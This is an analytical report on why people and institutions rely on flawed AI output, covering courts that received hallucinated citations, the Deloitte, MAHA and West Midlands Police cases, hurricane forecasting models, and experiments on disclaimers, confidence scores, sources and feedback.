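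The download Pfefferkorn used also contained 160 American cases involving people without lawyers, or 58% of the combined total. Britain has a similar pattern. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), the barrister Matthew Lee classes 64% of his first 100 entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers or law firms. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors, and that his collection includes suspected and disputed cases.

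Totals also depend heavily on who is counting and how. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism count of at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. The count includes a police officer who used Microsoft's Copilot to write a tear-jerking victim statement, which was a serious misuse of AI but not a fabricated citation.

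### Tools sold for legal research

Legal publishers offer AI tools that search their own collections of real cases before answering, which should make invented cases rarer. Some advertised these tools as free of hallucinations. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 did. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so these rates include errors other than invented cases. Because the link works, a citation to a real but irrelevant decision may be harder to catch than a citation to an invented one.

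Those results describe products that are now more than two years old. The court records are newer, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Westlaw's AI tools appear in six of Pfefferkorn's 34 cases with a named tool, and LexisNexis's appear in three. Six of Charlotin's 50 entries name a tool, and two of those list Fastcase, one of them together with Google's AI. When a lawyer has used two tools, the entry doesn't show which one was at fault. The cases do show that paying for a legal product hasn't protected lawyers who don't check their citations, and a product's reputation may be one reason they don't check.

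### Different failures in 2026

Lawyers on both sides of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, cited cases that didn't exist. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find six of the cases cited in three filings, four from the city's lawyers and two from the plaintiff's. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had used AI and a local lawyer had signed without checking the citations. The plaintiff's lead lawyer, Kathleen Wilson, had drafted her brief with a program called First Drafts. The city's lead lawyer, Kathryn Williams, had used research software that her firm had acquired about 90 days earlier.

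Aycock doesn't mention either side noticing the other's invented cases, so the adversarial system seems to have failed here. It should be good at catching such errors, as it was in *Mata*. Aycock cancelled the trial and removed all four lawyers from the case.

Stephen Aarons, a New Mexico lawyer, had ChatGPT summarise a trial for his appeal against a client's murder conviction. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that his brief included four witnesses who didn't exist, two of them police officers. It also attributed false testimony to three real people, including statements about threats from the defendant, and misrepresented two precedents.

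Aarons had to compare the summary with the trial transcript to catch the fabricated witnesses, because no legal database would have revealed them. That comparison takes far longer than looking up a case, and avoiding it may have been the reason for requesting a summary. Olaque (2026), in *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*, quotes Aarons telling the justices that he "assumed" he would get a "bulletproof summary of proceedings" and didn't check it against the transcript.

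Judges have also accepted false legal citations. The California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026) concerned a mother who sought a protective order for her son against his father. The father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.*, supposedly from 2005, and misstated the legal definition of abuse. The mother's lawyer pointed out both errors. The trial judge ruled for the father anyway, in a passage that copied the brief almost word for word, including a missing space. The appeal court reversed the ruling in May 2026, about 17 months later, and sent the case to a different judge.

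The false citation visibly misplaced a 2005 decision in the fifth series of California's appeal reports, although decisions from as late as 2010 appear in the fourth. But someone in a hurry who searched only for the case name might have been reassured to find a real 2004 case called *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.*, which concerned an unrelated custody question.

The appeal judges never mention AI, and Charlotin's database lists the tool as "Implied". The trial judge may have copied the passage more to save time than because they trusted it. Either way, a specific and correct warning to the judge made no difference.

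In another Californian case, *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a divorced couple were arguing over their dog, and nobody flagged the fabricated citations in time. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the ex-wife's lawyer cited two nonexistent cases in a letter, then submitted a declaration to the court that cited one of them. The ex-husband's lawyer replied without questioning it. According to the law firm AALRR's *a plaintiff a defendant and a judge walk into an ai trap*, after the ex-wife won, the ex-husband's lawyer drafted the judge's order and repeated the invented authorities in it.

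The appeal court let the order stand because the ex-husband had raised the problem too late, but it said that a judge who relies in material part on fictional cases abuses the court's discretion. The judges in *H. C.* applied that rule two months later. Two lawyers and a judge had handled the citations in *Torres Campos* before anyone objected. The last two had an additional reason to believe the cases were real, because someone else had already relied on them.

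### Trust and other explanations

The totals don't show that lawyers trust AI because it writes like a lawyer. Calculating an overreliance rate requires a count of all the wrong answers people receive, and court records contain only those that one person accepted and another caught. If users had spotted and removed fake citations from 200,000 other drafts, the 2,334 known cases would imply an overreliance rate of about 1%. If they had removed them from only 2,334 drafts, the rate would be 50%. Nobody knows how many drafts users corrected. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

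Changes in the number of cases over time are also hard to interpret. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for fake citations, so better detection must explain some of the earlier growth. More people using AI would also produce more cases, even if each user became more careful. The recent fall could mean that models invent fewer citations, that users check more, or that judges have stopped writing about routine incidents. If Charlotin is right that better models explain most of the fall, people may be trusting AI as much as before and getting caught less often.

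Lawyers' own explanations are more informative, but lawyers have a motive to present themselves as naive. Judge Castel had to find bad faith before he could impose sanctions on his own initiative, so honest ignorance was the best available defence.

| Lawyer | Explanation given | Reason for doubt, or the judge's view |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, *Mata* | Didn't think ChatGPT could invent cases | Had searched for one and failed to find it |
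| LoDuca, *Mata* | Relied on a long-standing colleague | Knew the colleague had no experience of federal law |
| Wilson, *Withers* | Didn't know what a hallucinated case was | Filed more invented cases two months after the hearing |
| Williams, *Withers* | The points of law were correct | Her firm's policy required lawyers to check the tool's output |
| Local lawyers, *Withers* | Didn't know their co-counsel had used AI | Judge found them careless, not dishonest |
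| Aarons, New Mexico | Assumed the summary would be sound | A justice said such cases were in the news every day |

Misplaced trust fits Schwartz best, at least at the start, because in March 2023 ChatGPT was a few months old and few lawyers had heard of invented cases. It could also fit Aarons, who told Reuters that he hadn't understood how far AI could "hallucinate" facts (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*). Courts had been publishing warnings for years by then, but most concerned invented precedents, and he may not have expected invented witnesses.

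Misplaced trust is a poor explanation for Wilson's later conduct. In January 2026 she stood before a federal judge and apologised for citing cases that an AI program had made up. In March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes, again without checking. She must have known by then that these tools can invent things, so a warning about hallucinations would have told her nothing new. She may have thought another error unlikely, been short of time, or acted out of habit, but Aycock didn't establish which.

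Williams had attended training on AI, and her firm had a rule against what she did. Her defence suggests a different motive, since she stressed that the law was as she had stated it, whatever the status of the cases. A lawyer who is sure of the conclusion may treat citations as a formality, relying on their own judgement more than on the tool's. Aycock gave her no credit for being right, quoting an Alabama judge who had called this kind of accuracy "a stroke of pure luck".

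The local lawyers in *Withers*, like LoDuca in *Mata*, trusted a colleague and so relied on the AI's output without knowing it, as a client or judge might. This failure is much older than chatbots, but chatbots have made it more dangerous because a colleague's draft can now contain errors that the colleague has never read.

Some people may use AI without intending to. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an invented case, which the newspaper understood to have come from an AI answer in an internet search. The report, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), adds that two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

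Workload and cost probably contribute to many of the cases. Pfefferkorn cites a 404 Media article in which lawyers who had been caught explained themselves, and mentions heavy caseloads, unreliable support staff, illness and caring for relatives. These pressures are worst in small practices with nobody to share the work. Schwartz similarly said he turned to ChatGPT as a "last resort" after his firm's database proved inadequate.

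Pressure can explain why someone uses a chatbot and why they skip a long check, such as reading a trial transcript. It explains less well why they would skip a lookup that takes a minute. A lawyer who skips that lookup must think the risk is very small, not expect to be caught, or not think about it at all. A citation that looks right could encourage all three. But many of these lawyers seem never to have looked closely at the citations, and in those cases the citations' appearance can't have done much beyond failing to raise suspicion.

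People without lawyers account for most of the cases. Many can't afford a lawyer, and they may not know that they're expected to look up citations, or how to do it. They may use a chatbot without trusting it much, like people who ask AI about their health because they can't get an appointment.

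## How public bodies and companies come to rely on AI tools

Unlike a court filing, a government report or police briefing usually has no opponent with a reason to look up every citation, so its accuracy depends on checks by its writers and recipients. Three failures, two of them documented in official records, show how those checks can go wrong. All three came to light because journalists, academics or politicians were already interested in the documents, so they can't show how often such failures happen.

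### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software behind penalties for people on income support. According to a letter from Deloitte that the Department of Finance (2025) released, the firm proposed using a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the framework's computer code and described the risks and safeguards, and DEWR agreed after assessing the proposal.

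The known errors came from a different use of AI, which the department hadn't assessed. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. The resulting report credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with a book she never wrote and cited it six times, with a different page range each time.

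Deloitte had trained the team to compare AI output with the sources. On 2 September 2025 it wrote that staff had reviewed the output in line with its policies, correcting some errors and missing others. But six weeks later its chief executive accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

The department nearly found the problem itself. Emails that DEWR (2025) released show that an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "formatting issues" three days before the report was due. Nine concerned broken links. Most had a stray space in the address, but three led to an error page. A dead link is a reason to look for the source, though it doesn't prove that the source is missing. The official treated the dead links as formatting errors.

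Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the false references, and a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked about them seven weeks after delivery. That same day, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist pointed out a quotation attributed to a judge, supposedly from paragraphs 25 and 26 of court orders that have no such paragraphs. Deloitte later corrected that passage too.

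The department checked the references one by one only after the journalist's first questions. One footnote it marked as accurate had a web address that ended with the department's own domain name three times, each time followed by "+2". This looks like text copied from ChatGPT, which labels its sources in a similar way. The cited page did exist, so the department was right to mark the footnote as accurate, but anyone who recognised the label could have seen that AI had helped with the footnotes.

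On 8 September Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary at the department, complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors, and asked for the final payment back. Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a new review of the report, and the department published a corrected version in October. Further corrections followed in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

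Deloitte says the errors don't affect its findings. Rudge, quoted in Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*, said Deloitte had replaced single invented references with five or more real ones, which suggested that the original claims were never based on a particular source. Deloitte's list of corrections gives this some support. For example, the firm replaced an invented article on the social security system with a real one by the same author about the office of Australia's information commissioner, along with a paper by two other people. Perhaps the draft named only the author and the AI tool guessed the title, but the two articles have little in common.

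### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

The US government has disclosed much less about how the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) Commission produced its 2025 report on children's health. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promoted it as "gold-standard" science but refused to give details of who wrote it, according to an Associated Press story quoted in The Week's *White House tackles fake citations in MAHA report*. Outsiders therefore can't trace who added or approved the citations.

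Two reporters found the errors by looking up the sources and contacting the listed authors. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* identified seven sources that didn't seem to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, for example, had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety that the MAHA report attributed to her. The reporters spent five days on the report's 522 citations, according to Gizmodo.

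AI probably invented these sources, but the government hasn't confirmed it. PolitiFact calls generative AI "a likely culprit". When reporters asked whether the authors had used it, the White House press secretary referred them to the health department, which didn't reply to PolitiFact.

A modest spot check might have prevented the embarrassment. A reviewer who looked up 100 of the 522 citations at random would have had a 78% chance of finding at least one of the seven. With 20 citations the chance falls to 24%, but those 20 would probably have included at least one of the dozens with a broken link, a wrong author or a wrong issue number. That would have been enough to warn a reviewer who took such faults seriously, though the White House, like the Australian official, called them "formatting issues".

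Checking that each source existed wouldn't have caught every error. The report cited a real review of antidepressants as evidence that therapy works at least as well as medication, but the review compared the drugs only with each other and with a placebo. NOTUS later reported that the government had replaced the citations to all seven nonexistent studies.

### A football match that never took place

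In November 2025 the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its supporters. A safety advisory group convened by the city council had decided, on the advice of West Midlands Police, that they should get no tickets. The police's written case mentioned a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that Microsoft's chatbot Copilot had made up.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, described the error's path in a letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee. This timeline combines his letter (Guildford, 2026) with the committee's report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

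| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | The force's intelligence manager searches with Copilot for Maccabi's last match in Britain and emails the result to the silver commander, who is planning the operation and notes it in the plan |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager repeats it at the first meeting of the senior command group |
| 16 October | The advisory group decides to exclude Maccabi's fans |
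| 24 October | The group meets again, with a written police report that includes the false match |
| 1 December | Guildford tells MPs that the error came from "social media scraping" |
| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs that it came from a Google search and that the force doesn't use AI |
| 9 January | Guildford learns that Copilot was the source |

The force had a process for validating intelligence, but some of the report bypassed it. Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of constabulary, found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing the report, and concluded that the force hadn't properly validated all the material. Once the false match was in the commander's plan, it would have looked like any other police information. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot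 was unauthorised and that staff didn't initially tell Guildford about it.

A phone call to the Metropolitan Police could have exposed the error, because they would have known how Maccabi's fans behaved if the club had played in London two years earlier. The JC's *Senior officers from the force made the admission to a parliamentary committee* reports that MPs asked why nobody had called the Met. Guildford replied that the false match was irrelevant and only one element of an eight- or nine-page document.

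Guildford may be right that the match mattered little, because the advisory group had decided eight days before it considered the written report. However, the commanders who recommended the ban had probably seen the claim. Cooke also lists seven other inaccuracies in the report. The police claimed, for instance, that 5,000 officers had been deployed when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024, but the Dutch police put the number at 1,200. Guildford called the larger figure a "professional assumption". The committee saw confidential evidence that key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, so AI may have contributed to some of these errors.

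Cooke and the committee both blame confirmation bias. Officers had come to see Maccabi's fans as unusually dangerous and accepted information that fitted this view. Neither inquiry suggests that the surface quality of Copilot's output made any difference, and the date and opponent's name it gave left little room for polish.

### Why several reviewers can miss the same error

Several people reviewed each document, or should have. More reviewers should mean fewer errors, but only if they don't rely on each other. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of errors. Three such reviewers working independently would miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If each expects the others to find the errors and so catches only 40%, together they would miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, slightly more than the 20% one careful reviewer would miss alone.

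Psychologists call this weakening of effort diffusion of responsibility, and the records contain signs of it. When Deloitte asked the department to approve its first statement to the press, an official declined because the statement depended on "Deloitte's assurance processes and assertions". The report depended on them too, but the department had accepted it. The Home Affairs Committee thought the advisory group hadn't wanted to second-guess the police but should have challenged them, because the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

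In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating five people over the Maccabi case. It alleges that a staff member took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, that an officer who compiled the report failed to ensure its accuracy, and that Guildford failed to ensure proper scrutiny. If these allegations are true, at least three people could have stopped the error.

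But these records show who didn't check more clearly than they show why. Reviewers may have been short of time, or may have already believed the claims. Some did check, but for the wrong kind of fault. The Australian official who listed the broken links, for example, was reading the footnotes closely, but for formatting errors. More people checking for the same errors would have made the report tidier, and so made it look more trustworthy, even if its sources were still invented.

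Asking for more documentation can also lead to more errors. The advisory group's chair wanted information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The police responded with a report that contained far more material than their spoken briefings, and more errors. Cooke found the silver commander's first spoken briefing broadly accurate. A detailed official document can carry more authority than a conversation, as lawyers' filings did for the judges who repeated invented cases from them, but every added detail needs checking.

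### What a buyer can know in advance

Deloitte's letter about its AI tools is an example of the reassurance an organisation may offer. Deloitte called MyAssist "enterprise grade", explained that a private cloud kept clients' information confidential, and described its staff training. Security matters, but it doesn't prevent a tool from citing a book that doesn't exist, and Deloitte gave no error rate for completing citations, the task on which the tools failed.

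One purchase can't show how governments usually choose AI tools, but other buyers face the same difficulty. They can inspect a contract or a security certificate before signing, but they have to test a tool to learn how often it is right on their own work. A short demonstration is a poor substitute, because a tool that is wrong 5% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 randomly chosen tasks all right, and sellers don't have to choose the tasks at random. Benchmark scores come from larger tests, but usually of different tasks. Vendors may also overstate how reliable their tools are, as buyers of "hallucination-free" legal tools discovered.

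Approval to use AI for one task doesn't show that it can be trusted with another. The department had agreed to the use of AI for analysing code, and Deloitte attributed no errors to that tool in its letters. This is only weak evidence that the analysis was sound. Anyone can check whether a cited book exists, but few outsiders could check Deloitte's conclusions against the department's code. An error in the analysis might have mattered more than a false footnote, and newspapers would have been much less likely to report it.

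### How hurricane forecasters judge AI models

The US National Hurricane Center has a better basis for deciding how far to rely on AI, because it compares forecasts with what storms do. Meteorologists score a forecast of a storm's path by measuring the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions at a given time. They average these errors separately for forecasts one day ahead, two days ahead and so on. If one model's five-day forecasts miss by 200 miles on average and another's by 140, the second has 30% less error.

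The center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (Agence France-Presse, 2026). On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, 2026) compares it with the center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

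Forecasters who know this can rely on the model more for a storm's path than for its strength. Lee and See would call this specificity. The output's appearance would not help them, because a line on a map looks equally precise whichever model produced it.

This is possible because the outcome is visible to everyone within days, and forecasters can largely agree on where the storm went, whatever they hoped or expected. They also make new forecasts every few hours, so even one storm provides many comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because a model that is wrong about a storm in the morning will often be wrong about it in the afternoon. Each season has a limited number of storms, and a good average can hide a rare, dangerous miss, so forecasters need to keep updating the record.

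Few government decisions get feedback as good as storm forecasts do. It may take years to see whether a recommendation on welfare policy was good, and people will disagree even then. The ban in Birmingham kept Maccabi's fans away from the match, so nobody could see how they would have behaved there. But whether a book exists or a football match took place is at least as clear as where a storm went, and much quicker to check. Deloitte and the police could have measured how often their tools got such facts right before relying on them.

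## Experiments on warnings, confidence displays and checking aids

Most people who use AI tools don't have a running record of hits and misses, as the forecasters did. Designers have tried to help them with disclaimers, confidence scores, links to sources and enforced pauses. Any of these can make people more cautious, but people who simply accept fewer answers reject right ones along with wrong ones. A good remedy lowers acceptance of wrong answers without lowering acceptance of right ones.

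Research on the opposite problem, underreliance, can make the same mistake. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23. They count greater acceptance as success, and one of the methods they find most promising is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. When Li and Aral showed people random numbers of this kind, people's trust varied with the numbers.

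*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies and separates three steps: doubting an answer, checking it, and deciding whether to use it. Nearly all the studies measured the last step, but few measured the first two. So when a remedy fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored it, checked the answer and missed the error, or found the error and used the answer anyway.

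### Disclaimers

ChatGPT's standard warning reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases, then read an argument, supposedly from ChatGPT, for the other possible diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% of the time without it.

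This is a weaker test than the title suggests. The students followed little of the advice, so a warning could do little to reduce their reliance on it. The confidence interval is also wide, from less than half the odds of a change to 2.6 times the odds. The researchers deliberately made every case ambiguous, so the experiment can't show whether a warning helps people tell wrong advice from right.

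*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found a more favourable result. About 400 Americans answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in two pictures. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had selected so that good and bad advice were equally common, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Two other groups got different remedies: highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that implied an answer without stating it. On the logic questions, only the reminder significantly improved this ratio, which covers cases where the person and the AI had disagreed:

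appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice followed ÷ share of wrong advice followed

But the ratio can also rise when people follow less of the right advice. Someone who follows 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice scores 2, while someone who follows 30% and 10% scores 3. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. In the picture task, people who saw the reminder gave the advice less weight on average, but their estimates were no more accurate. They each answered only four questions, so they had little time to start ignoring the reminder, which the researchers thought might happen with longer use.

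Medical disclaimers have become rarer in AI answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the only 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The older disclaimers didn't closely match the level of risk. The 2022 model attached one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions.

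Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers about medical images that carried disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks like a mistake, because averaging the published rates for that year's four models gives about 10%. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, attached disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image.

These figures count only statements that the model isn't a medical professional or can't replace one, not advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) counted both in four models' answers to 227 questions from real patients, collected in July 2025. The models had mostly stopped describing their own limits, but 97% of the 908 answers still advised consulting a professional.

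Nearly every answer included a referral, even when the patient probably didn't need to go. Reis and colleagues classed 34% of the questions as suitable for self-care or a later appointment, and the referrals didn't distinguish these from the rest. The wording was more useful, because answers to urgent questions more often advised getting help immediately.

Disclaimers can also depend on the format of the question. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on low back pain. The models included disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but 28% of answers about images. For some leading models, the rate fell to zero on images, though each answered only five such questions.

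Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, but they didn't test whether disclaimers change what readers do. The experiments that tested this give little reason to expect much effect from a disclaimer shown on every answer.

Warnings about particular failures look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 British adults judge an AI's assessments of skin lesions. One group first learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the AI's assessment. This brought their trust in individual assessments closer to the AI's performance, but had no reliable effect on the calibration of their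 trust in the system as a whole. The set of cases a participant saw made much more difference than what the researchers had told them.

### Confidence scores

Unlike a fixed disclaimer, a confidence score can differ from one answer to the next. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered alone, saw a suggestion marked as high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The suggestions came from a script and were right half the time.

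In eight puzzles the confidence matched the suggestion (high when it was right or low when it was wrong), and accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after people saw the suggestion. In seven puzzles the confidence was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points, which could be due to chance. On the researchers' odds-based measures, people's tendency to follow wrong advice was about three times as high with misleading confidence as with matching confidence (0.46 against 0.14), and their tendency to reject right advice was almost 12 times as high (6.29 against 0.54).

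Fregosi and colleagues call the two conditions "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but the confidence scores in the first perfectly separated right suggestions from wrong ones, which is discrimination. Real scores rarely do this nearly as well. The two conditions also used different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so the puzzles could explain some of the gap. Participants rated high-confidence suggestions as clearly more useful than low-confidence ones (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence fitted the suggestion made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09).

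In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a more realistic kind of miscalibration. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which city a photograph showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The well-calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5. Only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI recognised what was wrong with it.

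In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback after each practice question and a summary of the AI's performance. About three-quarters of participants now recognised the miscalibration. People followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, so their final results were no better overall. Their average trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although it was as accurate as before. They seem to have taken its excessive confidence as a sign that its answers were worse.

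Neither Fregosi's nor Li's team included a group that saw no confidence scores, so their results show that good scores are better than bad ones but don't show that adding scores helps. In direct comparisons, highlighting uncertain words didn't significantly improve the reliance ratio on the logic questions in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, and in Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting only doubtful statements lowered trust. However, Steyvers and colleagues' simulation suggested that wording matched to a model's internal confidence helps people judge its answers.

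### Sources and factuality indicators

Sources let readers check an answer instead of relying on the tool's stated confidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. Explanations, by contrast, increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, according to Blanchard and colleagues' review.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check facts that an AI had extracted from science articles. They gave 162 people 15 answers each, about 30% of them wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates of acceptance and accuracy, assuming exactly 30% of answers were wrong.

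| Help | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Answers judged correctly | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups behaved very differently. People with the explanation accepted well over half of the wrong answers. If only 5% of answers had been wrong and everyone had behaved in the same way, this group would have had the highest overall accuracy, at about 95%, but they would have done just as well by accepting every answer.

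The explanations in Irons and colleagues' study were especially misleading because the researchers instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, while telling participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. An explanation that weighed the evidence might do less harm. Compared with the full article, the matching paragraphs saved time and seem to have led people to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. People did best with the full article when an answer drew on several parts of it.

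Icons and confidence labels take less effort to use. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, a sentence about how far sources agreed, or no indicator. The type of indicator had a very small effect on trust, and that effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

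That disappearance isn't surprising, because someone who knows that an answer is wrong doesn't need a label. The ratings before the reveal are more informative. The researchers had put high and low confidence labels on both right and wrong answers, so the labels didn't indicate which answers were right. High confidence still raised perceived accuracy by about 0.15 points on a five-point scale, as much as being right did. If the labels had matched the answers perfectly, the two effects together would have made people rate right answers only about 0.3 points higher than wrong ones. Participants saw screenshots and couldn't open the sources, so the experiment provides little evidence about sources that people can read.

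The effects may be weak partly because people disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so they wouldn't need to check it themselves.

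### Feedback

People can learn to interpret a misleading confidence score if they find out each time whether the answer was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched coloured dots move for a second, saw an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots, and judged whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could do better than chance only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. They got the result immediately after each of 50 trials.

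| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Well centred | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By that standard, this is the clearest success of any remedy. People at first accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong verdicts. By the end, they accepted 19% of its wrong verdicts and 92% of its right ones.

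Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. A person turns the AI's stated confidence *c* into a belief *v*, the probability that the AI is right:

log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is how strongly the person responds to the score. After each trial, the person compares *v* with the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and changes both numbers by a fraction of the difference. At the start *b* averaged 0.60, so people thought an AI with 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. If the AI is then wrong and the person's learning rate is 0.2, baseline trust falls by 0.2 × 0.65, or 0.13, and the belief drops only to about 62%, so it takes a run of errors to change it a lot.

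When confidence was reversed, 44% of people never learned to judge the AI well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Their *w* ended close to zero, so they had stopped following the score but hadn't learned to interpret it in reverse.

Learning was unusually easy in this experiment because the task and the AI never changed, and the score was so informative that a perfect learner could have judged 97% of verdicts correctly. A chatbot user, by contrast, may ask about a rash, a tax form and a recipe in one evening, and the model may change before they learn how any of the answers turned out. Their feedback is also uneven, because someone who acts on a wrong answer may discover the error, but someone who rejects a right answer usually doesn't find out. Unwarranted distrust can therefore last longer than unwarranted trust.

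Experience without feedback doesn't seem to be enough to calibrate people's trust in an AI tool. Ventura and colleagues' participants judged 15 skin lesions without learning the correct diagnoses, and their trust became no better calibrated. That fits Jones and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's record mattered only to people who learned the right answers.

### Friction

Another approach, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see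 the suggestion.

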